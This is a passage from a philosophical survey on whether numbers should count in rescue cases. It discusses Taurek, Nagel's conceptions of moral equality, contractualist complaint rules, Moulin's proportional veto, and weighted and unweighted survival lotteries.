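The difference is clearest when one person already expects help. Suppose a doctor is about to give a drug to Al and learns that Bob would live one day longer with it than Al would. The doctor does not think the extra day makes it better to give Bob the drug instead, since Al would lose everything so that someone else could gain slightly more. The doctor isn't partial to either patient, and would say the same if Bob were first in line and Al stood to gain the extra day. But Outcome Anonymity requires the two rescues to be equally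 good apart from the extra day, which would make it better to give the drug to Bob.

This dispute matters for other questions too. An abstract of the argument in the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2024) lists other conclusions that philosophers have drawn from Outcome Anonymity, including a theorem of John Broome's about adding welfare and objections to the idea that what matters is how outcomes affect particular people. It calls the weaker Anonymity "the essence of being impartial". Larry Temkin's *Neutrality and the Relations between Different Possible Locations of the Good* (2019) similarly questions whether neutrality requires us to treat people as we treat places and times. Moving a benefit from one place to another need not deprive anyone of it, but moving it from Al to Bob deprives Al.

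Defenders of Outcome Anonymity can argue for it without claiming that it is part of impartiality. *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases* derives it from transitivity and the principle that, other things equal, it is better to bring better lives into existence than worse ones, even if different people will live them. A chain of replacements roughly illustrates the connection, starting with a future in which Dan will live at level 9 and Eve at 0. Finn replaces Dan at 9, then Dan replaces Eve at 0, and then Eve replaces Finn at 9. If replacing one future person with another at the same level never changes how good the outcome is, the final future, with Eve at 9 and Dan at 0, is exactly as good as the first.

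A follower of Taurek can reject each replacement by saying that the lives of different people are only on a par, but this is more awkward than in the rescue case. The same paper considers a change that makes existing people better off and also replaces worse-off future people with different, better-off ones. If we can't say that the replacement is better, we may have to accept that the change as a whole doesn't improve the world, which is hard to believe. A critic of Outcome Anonymity could say that people's identities matter only if they already exist and stand to lose something, but would then need to explain why the value of lives works differently before those lives begin.

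### Armour for six soldiers

In 2006, Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman proposed a different equality-based argument for saving more people. In their example, as Muñoz reports it, six soldiers are under fire, one at one outpost and five at another. Their commander can get armour to only one outpost, and any soldier without it will die. If there were enough armour for everyone, the commander would have to distribute it equally. Since there is not, Hsieh and colleagues think the commander should come as close as possible to an equal distribution, which means sending the armour to the five.

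Whether saving the five comes closest to the ideal depends on how we measure closeness. Let 1 stand for a soldier who gets armour and 0 for one who doesn't. The ideal is then (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), saving the five is (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and saving the one is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The table also includes the other possible numbers of soldiers with armour.

| Soldiers with armour | Euclidean distance from the ideal | Largest shortfall for any soldier | Sum of differences between pairs |
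|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.45 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, favours the five. To calculate it, we square each soldier's shortfall, add the squares and take the square root. Here each shortfall is 0 or 1, so the distance is the square root of the number of soldiers left without armour. Ranking distributions by this distance is the same as ranking them by how many soldiers survive, so Taurek has no reason to accept it as a neutral measure of closeness to equality.

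Muñoz suggests that Taurek could use the largest shortfall instead. If even one soldier goes without, that soldier is as far from the ideal as anyone can be, so saving five scores no better than saving one. But saving all five also scores no better than saving only one of them, and Taurek agrees that letting the other four die for nothing would be worse. Taurek could respond by not treating closeness as a single number. On one such view, a distribution is closer to the ideal than another only if it leaves someone with a smaller shortfall and nobody with a larger one. Saving the five is then closer than saving only one of them, but neither closer nor further than saving the lone soldier.

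The last column uses a measure of inequality from Temkin's earlier work. We compare every pair of soldiers and add up the differences between them. If the lone soldier gets the armour, five pairs differ, because that soldier is better off than each of the others. If the five get it, five pairs also differ, because each of them is better off than the lone soldier, so the two distributions are equally unequal. Letting everyone die removes all inequality, and saving one soldier is less unequal than saving three. Equality in this sense concerns how the soldiers fare relative to one another, so it can't be a reason to save more of them.

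Hsieh and colleagues can reply that they don't appeal to an independent measure of equality that Taurek already accepts. They mean a duty to rescue the soldiers equally, which a commander who lets everyone die has not even tried to fulfil. Muñoz takes this to be, in effect, a duty to spread goods as broadly as possible. Such a duty may be defensible, but people can matter equally without it. For example, someone who cares only about total welfare gives everyone's welfare the same weight but doesn't think it better to spread a fixed amount more widely.

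The duty can also conflict with the usual reason for counting numbers. Suppose we can give half shares of some good to 100 people or full shares to 99 of them. Taurek would permit the half shares, but Muñoz observes that a duty of equal rescue seems to require them. If a half share does half as much good as a full one, 100 half shares do only as much good as 50 full ones, so the duty would require us to give up almost half of the possible benefit to avoid leaving one person out.

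## When does equal standing give each person a veto?

Kamm, Zhang, and Hsieh and colleagues all tried to show that equal concern supports saving the many, but other philosophers think it gives a reason to protect each person from the many. In a 1977 lecture, given the year Taurek's paper appeared, Nagel suggested that utilitarians, defenders of individual rights and egalitarians all accept that people are moral equals, but disagree about which parts of a person's point of view matter and how to combine different people's points of view. On his account, rights theorists and egalitarians both rely on some form of unanimity, which gives each individual something like a veto.

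### Nagel's three conceptions of moral equality

Utilitarians count nearly all of a person's interests and add them to everyone else's, which Nagel compares to majority rule. Defenders of rights count much less, only a protected area that is the same for everyone and that nobody may interfere with. An act must respect each person's rights separately, so violating even one person's rights rules it out, however many people would gain. Nagel calls this a "limited veto" over how others may treat us. The veto covers only certain kinds of treatment, and most acts violate nobody's rights, so people usually still have many permissible options.

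Egalitarians, as Nagel describes them, consider as wide a range of interests as utilitarians do, but rank them by urgency. An arrangement should be acceptable first from the standpoint of everyone's most basic needs, then their next most basic, and so on. Basic needs can conflict, so complete agreement is often impossible, and Nagel proposes getting as close to it as we can. For each option, we find the person with most reason to object. We then choose the option for which that person's objection is weakest.

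Nagel's example is a parent who is changing jobs and must move either to an expensive city or to a pleasant suburb. One child is healthy and happy, and would thrive in the suburb but dislike the city. The other has a painful disability, and treatment in the city would make that child less miserable, though not happy. Nagel stipulates that the first child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city. He gives no figures, but these fit his description.

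| | Suburb | City |
|---|---|---|
| First child's welfare | 9 | 4 |
| Second child's welfare | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

Adding the figures favours the suburb. Nagel thinks helping the second child is more urgent, so moving to the city would be the egalitarian decision, although other considerations might outweigh this urgency. He then imagines a third child, as happy and healthy as the first. If this child has the same figures as the first, the totals become 19 for the suburb and 11 for the city, but Nagel finds the second child's need exactly as urgent as before.

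The second child has priority here because they are badly off, not because they have more to lose. The second child would lose 2 from a move to the suburb, while the first would lose 5 from a move to the city. If we measured objections by the size of the loss, the first child would have the stronger one.

Nagel traces the method of comparing people in pairs to the way we come to care about others. We imagine ourselves in each person's place, one at a time, and so acquire a separate concern for each. People's claims, he writes, do not "go into a big hopper with all the others". Someone who imagines being Al, then Bob, then Cait will find three people who each fear death, and nobody who faces two deaths. This explains why the method can seem natural, but it does not rule out adding, because a utilitarian can also imagine each life in turn and then combine the results.

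### What rights leave open in a rescue

Nagel denies that anyone could have a literal right to life that works as a veto. In the drug case, someone dies whatever the owner does. If each patient had a right to stay alive, every choice would violate somebody's right, including giving the drug to nobody. Nagel allows that there may be real dilemmas in which every option is wrong, but he thinks they arise only when distinct principles clash, never from a single principle.

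A right *not to be killed* avoids the problem, because it restricts only what other people may do. The owner can respect all six patients' rights by killing none of them. Nagel adds that such a right does not require us to minimise killings, since it also forbids murdering one person to prevent several murders. He admits this is hard to explain, and suggests the explanation must involve the relation between the agent and the victim as well as the victim's interests.

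Al's right not to be killed therefore does not stop the rescuer from going to Bob and Cait, and their rights do not stop the rescuer from going to Al. By themselves, these rights would also allow the rescuer to go home. Taurek assumes that the rescuer must save someone, and he has to show that nothing else, such as the number of deaths, determines whom to save.

### Taurek's case for a free choice

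Suppose the patient who needs the whole dose is David, whom the owner of the drug knows and likes, while the other five are strangers. Taurek thinks the owner may save David, and expects many readers to agree. But if five deaths were so much worse than one that an impartial owner had a duty to prevent them, it is puzzling that merely liking David could cancel that duty. Liking him would not cancel it if the owner had a contract to deliver the drug to the five, or were an army doctor and the five were soldiers. Friendship can't be a competing obligation, because the owner would then be *required* to save David, and people who think it permissible to save him don't usually believe that. Taurek concludes that there was never a duty to save the five.

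As Doggett sets out the argument, a duty to save the many when everyone is a stranger would make it wrong to save a friend instead. Saving the friend is not wrong, so there is no such duty. The first premise is the doubtful one, because a reason may be strong enough to decide between strangers and still give way when acting on it would mean losing a friend. The contract and the army post show only that some duties are less flexible than a general duty to help people, which most people already believe.

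In Taurek's next argument, David owns the drug. Most people would allow him to take it himself. If someone told him that five deaths are worse than one, David could ask, "Worse for whom?" For each of the six, their own death would be worse. Taurek then extends David's permission to others on the principle that if you may spare yourself a loss instead of sparing a stranger some other loss, a third party with no special obligations may make the same choice for you.

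Suppose Y can either keep an arm or save the life of X, a stranger. Many people think Y may keep the arm. By Taurek's principle, a bystander who could save either X's life or Y's arm may then save the arm, and Taurek accepts this surprising result. Parfit begins his reply by asking whether some difference between Y and the bystander could explain why only the bystander must save the life. One obvious difference is that Y would lose an arm and the bystander would lose nothing. Taurek suspects that people who object to his conclusion half believe that Y should give up the arm too, but doubt that they could do it themselves. That may be true of some, but others think there is a limit to what morality can demand of Y, and a bystander who loses nothing can't appeal to that limit.

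The last argument concerns the losses themselves. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five in one room rather than one in another, because the five together are worth five times as much to him. He refuses to think about people in this way. He cares about damage to Michelangelo's *Pietà* even though the statue will not miss its arm, but he cares about a person losing an arm because that person will miss it. If five people die, none of them loses more than David would, just as many people's minor headaches don't give anyone a migraine.

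In *Counting the Numbers Fairly*, Chapman grants that extra victims may not make any loss greater, but asks why their losses should count for nothing. The number of people who suffer is separate from how much any of them suffers, and a larger number could make an outcome worse in its own way. Taurek would presumably ask again for whom it is worse. That reply will satisfy people who already doubt that an outcome can be worse overall when it is worse for some and better for others, but everyone else can accept what Taurek says about migraines and still think that five deaths are worse than one.

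Taurek's view resembles unanimity rule because he thinks that if one outcome is worse in itself than another, everyone ought to prefer the other. David is not morally defective for preferring to live, so his preference is enough to block the judgement that his survival is the worse outcome, even if there were fifty strangers. Nagel reads Taurek in much the same way, as arguing that saving the five is not the better choice from at least one point of view, so no option is acceptable to everyone and morality requires neither.

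David has a veto only if he is entitled to insist on his own interest. Taurek would help the person with more to lose if the difference between the two losses were great enough, but he thinks that in those cases the other person should want him to. Someone with a headache, for example, could hardly be entitled to insist on relief while a stranger died.

The permission to choose whom to save also doesn't extend to every way of choosing. Doggett takes Taurek to think that picking the richest or cleverest patient would wrong the others, but that using a counting rhyme would wrong nobody. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, similarly conclude that Taurek argues for something weaker than a duty to give everyone an equal chance.

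### The strongest complaint

Scanlon's contractualism, in its original form, gives people a veto whose force depends on how much they have at stake. We find the strongest complaint that any individual has against each option and compare the two. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, states a rule of this kind for risky choices. When the results are certain, it says that

Choosing X over Y is permissible if and only if the strongest complaint against Y is at least as strong as the strongest complaint against X.

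Therefore, only the person with the strongest complaint can block an option, and if the complaints are equally strong, either option is allowed. The table compares this rule with a right not to be killed and with Taurek's view.

| Choice | Right not to be killed | Taurek's view | Strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one life or five others | Blocks neither | Either is permissible | Either is permissible |
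| Save one stranger's life or another's arm | Blocks neither | Either is permissible | Save the life |
| Kill David for his drug or let five people die | Blocks the killing | Blocks the killing, because it violates David's rights | Blocks the killing if being killed gives a stronger complaint than being left to die |

In the first row, contractualists reach the same conclusion as Taurek unless something like the balancing argument breaks the tie. In the second row, their view is closer to common opinion than his.

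### When vetoes conflict

If a single objection made an option wrong, every option in the rescue case would be wrong, since all three people also object to the rescuer staying on shore. On Taurek's view, an objection only stops a rescue from becoming a duty, so whoever has the boat decides.

Political vetoes usually work differently, by keeping things as they are when a group can't agree to change them. Suppose the boat is already heading towards Al, and the rescuer may change course only if everyone in danger consents. Al refuses, and he survives. If the boat had been heading towards Bob and Cait, either could have refused, and both would have lived. The rule treats the three people alike, but it favours whichever option is the starting point.

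The best-known defence of unanimity in politics comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their book on constitutions, they judge a decision rule by how much an individual can expect to lose under it. If everyone has to agree, nobody need fear that the group will impose a loss on them. But they accept less demanding rules because complete agreement takes so long to reach.

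Rae, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, traces the ideal of consent from John Locke to Buchanan and Tullock and rejects it, describing consensual decision as "logically unattainable". When people disagree and something has to happen, whatever happens will be against somebody's will, even if the decision is to do nothing. Suppose Al shares a house with Bob and Cait, and his stove fills it with smoke. If a ban requires Al's consent, he can keep using the stove without the others' consent, but if using the stove requires everyone's consent, they can stop him without his. Giving everyone a veto over every outcome is impossible, so a rule that gives everyone a veto over *changes* favours the people who like things as they are.

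A small calculation shows how much this bias can matter. Suppose Al and two other people are each equally likely to favour or oppose a proposed change, whatever the others think. Under majority rule, Al has a 1/8 chance of getting a change he opposes and a 1/8 chance of missing one he wants. If changes must be unanimous, he never gets one he opposes, but his chance of missing one he wants rises to 3/8. If the two outcomes are equally bad, he does better under majority rule, which fits a general result in Rae's *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*. Al should prefer the veto only if getting an unwanted change is more than twice as bad as missing a wanted one. That may be true when the change would take away his home or his liberty. It is less likely when he has little to lose and needs other people's agreement to get more.

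This criticism does not apply directly to Taurek, who does not favour the course the boat is already on. But Rae also thinks that people cannot avoid being vulnerable to someone else's authority, and on Taurek's view Al, Bob and Cait are vulnerable to the rescuer's authority.

We could instead follow contractualists and reject the option that someone has the strongest complaint against. This gives a verdict even when everyone objects to something, but Chapman describes two difficulties. One is that the rule violates Outcome Anonymity, because it can favor one of two options that contain the same welfare levels in a different order. Suppose one option gives Tom, Dick and Harriet levels of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 1 and 2. Tom would lose 2 if we chose the first, while Dick and Harriet would each lose only 1 if we chose the second, so the rule picks the second. Someone who shares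 Muñoz's doubts about Outcome Anonymity can accept this result, because it matters to Tom that the 3 is his.

The other difficulty is harder to accept. Chapman gives three options:

| Option | Tom | Dick | Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| E | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Between C and D, Harriet would lose 7 under C and Tom would lose 5 under D, so D wins. Between D and E, Tom would lose 7 under D and the others would each lose 6 under E, so E wins. Between E and C, Dick would lose 6 under E and nobody would lose more than 2 under C, so C wins, and the three results form a cycle.

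We can stop by considering all three together and measuring each person's complaint against the best they could have had. The strongest complaint is then 7 against C, 7 against D and 6 against E, so we choose E. But if D becomes unavailable, we have to switch to C. Removing an option has made a permissible choice wrong, which never happens on Taurek's view.

In its simplest form, Nagel's urgency depends on how badly off people would be rather than how much they would lose, which avoids the circle. The lowest level is 2 under C, 1 under D and 3 under E, so E is best and C comes second. But any gain for the worst-off person, however tiny, then takes priority over any gain for someone slightly better off. Nagel finds this implausible, and suggests giving more urgency to a large improvement higher up the scale than to a very small one lower down. Chapman says it is unclear exactly how levels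 and losses should combine in such a view.

### How contractualists might let the numbers count

Nagel himself doubted that numbers could be irrelevant. Suppose we can prevent either severe hardship for some very poor people or less severe but still substantial hardship for a larger group who are a little better off but struggling to get by. He found it very hard to believe that the poorest must come first however large the second group is. He suspected that urgency itself depends on numbers, not just that utility sometimes outweighs urgency. If so, unanimity can't explain urgency, and he knew of no other foundation that would. He thought a plausible morality would show the influence of utility, rights and equality all together.

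Rüger proposes combining them. If one person has a much stronger claim than anyone on the other side, we ought to satisfy it. Otherwise we ought to produce the best outcome, which may mean adding claims together. Al can then block the cure of any number of headaches, but he can't block the rescue of Bob and Cait, because his claim is no stronger than either of theirs. This fits most people's judgements about both cases. On this view, equal standing gives a person a veto only when they have far more at stake than anyone on the other side.

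Contractualists could try to keep everyone's veto and ask what people would have agreed to in advance. Taurek describes a coastguard captain whose ship is midway between a crowd at the north end of a volcanic island and a handful of people at the south. He concedes that the captain may have a duty to go north, but he derives it from an agreement among the ship's owners. If none of them knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, a policy of saving the larger group gives each of them the best chance of survival. If Al, Bob and Cait are equally likely to be the one who is alone, each has a 2/3 chance of surviving under this policy and a 1/3 chance under a policy of saving the lone person. Nobody therefore has a reason to veto saving the larger group, even if they don't believe that two deaths are worse than one.

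Taurek points out that the argument fails if people know in advance where they will be. If a few islanders always live in the south, a policy of going north offers them much less for their money, and they could reasonably insist on lower payments or a different policy. An agreement among the owners also doesn't cover strangers on another island who have never contributed to the ship. We could ask the southerners to imagine not knowing where they live, but they would then be reasoning like Harsanyi's observer, and we would again have to explain why imaginary chances should matter to people whose actual chances are poor.

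Rüger attributes to Johann Frick a theory on which the strength of people's claims depends on what they can expect from a policy beforehand. A pill might cure a million people's headaches but give each of them a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If it would be sensible for each person to take the pill, nobody has a strong complaint beforehand, although we should expect about one death. So even when the chances are actual, the theory lets headaches outweigh a life, which contractualists wanted to prevent. Defenders of the theory may reply that we all take such risks for small benefits.

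Rüger rejects Frick's theory and prefers to ask how strong the strongest complaint is likely to be once we know who has lost. There is about a 63% chance that the pill will kill at least one person, who would have a far stronger complaint than anyone with a headache. But this approach gives the captain no reason to choose the north, because someone dies under either policy and the strongest complaint is equally strong against both. Considering complaints afterwards therefore stops the numbers from counting in either case, though they count in both if we consider people's prospects beforehand.

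### Sharing out veto power

Social choice theorists have dealt with conflicting vetoes differently, by limiting how much each person can block. In 1978 Dennis Mueller proposed that members of a group take turns to strike out the option they like least. There is one more option than there are people, so exactly one remains, and nobody gets their worst outcome. But the order of the turns can change the result, so the procedure fails Anonymity. Suppose Al likes the Alps best, then the beach, then a city break, while Bob likes the beach best, then the Alps, then the city. If Al goes first, he strikes out the city and Bob strikes out the Alps, so they go to the beach. If Bob goes first, he strikes out the city and Al strikes out the beach, so they go to the Alps.

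Hervé Moulin solved this problem in 1981 by giving veto power to groups according to their size. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, set out the rule as follows. If there are n voters and m options, any group of t voters can block

⌈mt/n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. As Kondratev and Ianovski, in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, put the idea, x% of the voters should be able to block about x% of the options.

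Suppose 100 people are choosing a meeting time. Sixty of them like the morning best, then the afternoon, then the evening. The other 40 like the afternoon best, then the evening, then the morning. Majority rule selects the morning. Under Moulin's rule, the 40 can block one option, because 3 × 40/100 is 1.2, which rounds up to 2, and subtracting 1 leaves 1. They block the morning. The 60 can also block only one option, so they can't rule out both the afternoon and the evening. Everyone prefers the afternoon to the evening, so only the afternoon is left.

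Moulin proved that at least one option always survives this process, and that any rule that allots veto power by group size alone and eliminates more options will sometimes eliminate all of them. In that sense, a group can't share more veto power equally without risking that every option becomes impermissible. Several options may survive, though. Ianovski and Kondratev found that about half do on average when there are many voters, few options and random preferences.

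An equal share of veto power lets one person block an option only if there are more options than people. In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev, four voters have five options, so each voter can block one, and a single option survives. When a fifth voter joins, nobody can block anything alone, and four options survive.

With two options, the formula becomes ⌈2t/n⌉ − 1, which is 1 if the group contains more than half the people and 0 otherwise. A majority can therefore block the option it opposes, and no other group can block anything. If the rescuer can save either Al or both Bob and Cait, Bob and Cait can together block Al's rescue, but Al can't block theirs. Likewise, the five patients in the drug case can block the treatment of the one. Equal veto power therefore amounts to majority rule when there are two options, and the rescuer must save the larger group.

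But the rescuer could also save nobody. If we add that as a third option and all three people rank it last, Bob and Cait can still block only one option, and they would have to block two to make sure that the rescuer comes to them. Both rescues therefore survive, as Taurek would say. The five patients still win, because five people out of six can block two options out of three. With three options, the rule requires more than two thirds of the people to force a rescue, like one of the rules that Muñoz compared to a moderate version of Taurek's view.

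Adding more options that everyone ranks below both rescues raises the threshold again. With m options in all, a group can force its own rescue only if it contains more than (m − 1)/m of the people.

| Options listed | Share of people needed to force a rescue |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 1/2 |
| 3 | More than 2/3 |
| 10 | More than 9/10 |

Once the options outnumber the people, a group must include everyone to force an option through, so Moulin's rule has the same result as unanimity rule in the two rescues. Deleting the options that nobody wants before applying the formula would restore majority rule. But in the meeting example, everyone ranks the evening below the afternoon, so we would delete the evening too. The 60 could then block the afternoon, and the 40 would have to come in the morning.

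## Does treating people equally mean giving them equal chances?

If Al, Bob and Cait can each stop a rescue from becoming a duty, the rescuer is free to choose between them, even on a whim. Many philosophers find this freedom hard to reconcile with equality and think the rescuer should draw lots, so that nobody's life depends on whom the rescuer happens to like. But a draw can give people equal chances in two senses, which conflict when the groups differ in size.

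### Two kinds of equal chance

A group lottery gives everyone the same chance of surviving, while a people lottery gives everyone the same chance of *deciding* who survives. The table compares both with saving the many in Foot's drug case, where the choice is between saving one patient and saving five. The last column gives the average number of survivors if the same emergency happened many times.

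| Rule | Lone patient's chance of surviving | Chance for each of the five | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the many | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| People lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | about 4.33 |
| Group lottery (a coin toss) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

For the people lottery, the average is (1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 5), or 26/6.

No single draw can give all six patients both an equal chance of being saved and an equal chance of deciding who is saved. Tossing a coin between the lone patient and the other five has the same effect as holding a draw in which the lone patient has five tickets and each of the others has one. This is acceptable to someone who wants people to have equal prospects, but not to someone who wants them to have an equal say.

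The two lotteries also differ in how many fewer people they save, on average, than always saving the larger group would. When one person is on one side and n people are on the other, the people lottery saves (n − 1)/(n + 1) fewer, which is always less than one. The coin saves (n − 1)/2 fewer, which is two in the drug case and about half a million if the larger group contains a million people.

### What Taurek says about the coin

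Readers often take Taurek to hold that the rescuer *must* toss a coin. Bradley (*Saving People and Flipping Coins*, 2009) and Lawlor (*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, 2006) both attribute this view to him. Henning (*From Choice to Chance?*, 2015) lists several other philosophers who do the same, including Hirose and Otsuka.

Doggett reads Taurek as treating the coin flip as optional, and Taurek's text fits that reading. Taurek asked why he should not give each person an equal chance, and went on, "Perhaps I could flip a coin." His argument about David also rules out a duty to flip one because, as Henning points out, an owner who may save David merely because he likes him can't also have a duty to let a coin decide.

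Lang and Lawlor argue that Taurek's preference for equal chances undermines his doubts about numbers. Taurek refuses to call five deaths worse than one because no single person suffers five deaths, but no single person enjoys the equality of a coin toss either. Each member of the larger group, considered alone, would prefer certain rescue to an even chance. We can therefore see the point of tossing only by comparing people with one another, and Lang and Lawlor think anyone who does this can also see the point of saving more people. They compare the rescuer to someone who has made equally important promises to six people and can keep either five of them or only the sixth. It seems sensible to keep the five, although they were not all made to one person.

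This is a good reason to think Taurek can't reject counting merely because groups have no experiences of their own. But he can consistently compare Al's chance with Bob's while refusing to add Bob's loss to Cait's.

### A chance in place of the good

The philosopher John Broome has an influential account of why fairness might call for a lottery. He holds that fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims should be satisfied equally. In a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, he writes that if all the candidates get the same amount, "fairness has been perfectly achieved", even if they get nothing.

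Letting Al, Bob and Cait all die would therefore be perfectly fair, but we shouldn't do it because it would be terrible. Once we decide to save someone, we can't avoid some unfairness, because one person's claim succeeds and another's equal claim fails. For Broome, a lottery reduces this unfairness by giving each person a "surrogate satisfaction", a chance of the good in place of the good itself. In the drug case, this view of fairness favours tossing a coin. But as Walden explains, Broome thinks that the good of saving more people can outweigh fairness. Broome can thus recommend saving the five while admitting that this is unfair to the one.

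In "Let Them Eat Chances" (1996), David Wasserman objected that a chance is not itself a good that we can hand out when the real good can't be shared. Saunders has argued that a chance of a benefit is a benefit, since almost everyone would rather have a chance than none. Henning accepts that people have this preference but denies that it proves Saunders's point. Suppose several hungry people are hoping for one can of food, and the organisers begin by giving everyone a can opener. Each person is better off with an opener than without one. But it would be a mean joke to tell the losers that they had at least received an opener, since the organisers could have given one only to the winner, along with the can.

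Another of Henning's examples is closer to the rescue case. A rescuer will either toss a coin between Al and Bob or save the one whose name is already on a slip of paper. If Bob thinks the slip is equally likely to bear either name, he has no reason to pay for the coin toss. If he thinks it slightly more likely to bear his own name, he should hope that the rescuer uses the slip. But if a fair chance had value apart from the survival it might lead to, that value could outweigh a small enough advantage, and Bob would have a reason to prefer the coin toss even though it made him more likely to die. Henning concludes that anyone who adds the value of the chance to the value of survival counts the same thing twice.

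The example is convincing about what is good for Bob. But a procedure can be fairer without being better for anyone, so there might still be a reason to toss the coin. Defenders of the coin toss would have to explain why it is fair without describing chances as goods that the rescuer shares out.

### Does the rescuer owe anyone a draw?

One such explanation is that lotteries keep prejudice out of the decision, because a rescuer who tosses a coin doesn't have to ask whom to save. Henning agrees that prejudice would be wrong but denies that only a lottery can exclude it. In a method adapted from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, the rescuer picks a date at random and saves the person whose birthday comes next. If Al's birthday is a week before Bob's, Al is saved on 358 of the 365 possible dates. The odds are very unequal, but the rescuer, who doesn't know either birthday, has favoured nobody.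 The rescuer could also save whoever blinks next, or simply pick someone, as we pick one passer-by in a crowd to ask the time.

A defender of lotteries might answer that people who think they are just picking may be acting on a hidden bias. Henning replies that a biased rescuer would probably go wrong earlier, when judging how strong the claims are. Sexists, for example, tend not to recognise that a woman's claim is as strong as a man's. If we distrust rescuers too much to ever let them pick, we should also distrust their judgement that the claims are equal and so call for a coin toss.

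Public bodies may also have to show everyone that they are impartial. Henning suggests that a quota would do this better than a lottery, for instance by requiring officials to save as many women as men. But a quota only guards against the prejudices its designers thought of, and Henning's example assumes a society whose members differ only in sex. In an ordinary hospital, officials could meet the quota and still favour their friends, so a lottery would still be useful there.

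A lottery can also be binding because people agree to it. If two people who share a car toss a coin for it, the loser gives up their claim for the afternoon. Castaways can rarely make such an agreement, and Henning finds no convincing reason why they would have to make one. If they would accept a coin toss only for fear that the rescuer might otherwise give them an even smaller chance, they would be consenting under duress.

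Henning shares the feeling that the rescuer ought to hold a draw, but doubts that it is very deep, since nobody would blame a lifeboat captain for failing to bring a coin. If rescuers have no duty to hold a draw, Harsanyi may have been right that Diamond's coin toss is no better than giving Al the prize. Taurek's followers would also have to accept that a rescuer may save one person instead of five without giving the five any chance. Henning expects many people, probably including some of those followers, to count this against Taurek.

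### One ticket each

Even if rescuers don't owe anyone a lottery, those who hold one must decide how to divide the chances. Kamm complained that a coin toss between groups takes no account of additional people. In 2004 the philosopher Jens Timmermann proposed an "individualist lottery" that does. In a passage that Bradley quotes, Timmermann describes a wheel of fortune with one sector for each of three islanders. If it stops at Al, the rescuer saves him. If it stops at Bob, the rescuer goes to Bob's island and, once there, acquires a duty to save Cait as well.

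Bob and Cait have better odds than Al only because a rescuer who has reached one of them can save the other without making anyone worse off. The odds are the same as in any people lottery, but this reasoning does not add Bob's claim to Cait's or give their island double weight.

Walden objects that the wheel could just as well select whom the rescuer abandons. Suppose that in the drug case the rescuer abandons the selected person's whole group. The lone patient then has a 5/6 chance of surviving and each of the five has a 1/6 chance, so fewer than two people survive on average. Everyone has one sector in both versions, and Walden sees no way to choose between them except by considering the numbers.

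Saunders, who also defends weighted lotteries, answered a similar objection from Hirose by working through the reversed draw. Suppose Bob's name is the first drawn for abandonment. Cait hasn't lost yet, so the rescuer must hold another draw between her and Al. If the draws continue until one name is left, each of the three has a 1/3 chance of being last. When Cait is last, the rescuer goes to her island and can save Bob too, without making things worse for Al. Al therefore still has a 1/3 chance of rescue, and Bob and Cait each have a 2/3 chance. The odds reverse only if Bob's bad luck in the first draw also counts against Cait. Timmermann's reasoning doesn't support this, because reaching Bob gives the rescuer a reason to save Cait, but abandoning him is no reason to abandon her.

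*Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (2011) grants that the individualist lottery is arguably the best way to ensure that each additional person makes a difference, but still recommends the coin to people who reject consequentialist reasoning, if they must use one or the other. Al, at least, has reason to prefer the coin, because his chance in the people lottery falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when Cait joins Bob, although he has as much to lose as before. Timmermann can tell him that a third person now needs a ticket, but not that Bob's and Cait's claims together outweigh his.

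In *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, Adams (2020) argues that it matters whether the chances belong to people or to groups. In the paper's example, John sees one person on one rock and two on another. He holds a draw that gives the first rock a 1/3 chance and the second 2/3, and the lone person wins. On his way there, he notices a third person on the second rock, so he draws again with odds of 1/4 and 3/4, and the second rock wins. Then he notices one more person on each rock, which makes two against four.

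These are the same proportions as in the first draw. Adams argues that if fairness requires only that each group's chance match its share of the people, the first result was fair after all and John must turn back to the first rock. But then the arrival of one person on each rock has reversed his duty, as though the newcomer on the first rock mattered more than the newcomer on the second.

Timmermann's version avoids this result, because the newcomers had no tickets in the first draw and are entitled to some. John also doesn't have to restart the lottery each time someone new appears. If three people have had equal chances and a fourth appears, he can give the newcomer a 1/4 chance of replacing the current winner. Each of the other three then has a chance of 1/3 × 3/4, which is also 1/4.

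### When groups overlap

A ticket is harder to interpret when its holder belongs to more than one group, a problem Vong (2020) examines in *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries*. *Constrained Fairness in Distribution*, a reply to Vong, gives an example with six people in which a good can go to only one of four couples: A and B, A and C, D and E, or D and F.

Equal chances are impossible here unless everyone's chance is zero. A gets the good whenever B or C does, so A's chance is the sum of theirs. Vong suggests that it is fair to give each couple a 1/4 chance, even though A and D then have a 1/2 chance and the others only 1/4.

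A people lottery needs an extra rule for A's ticket, which could send the good to either of two couples. Tossing a coin between those couples works in this example and gives every couple a 1/4 chance. But if we remove F, five people and three couples remain. D and E then have a 1/3 chance if the couples have equal chances, but a 2/5 chance if each person gets a ticket. Neither method favours anyone because of who they are, so we can't choose between them on grounds of impartiality.

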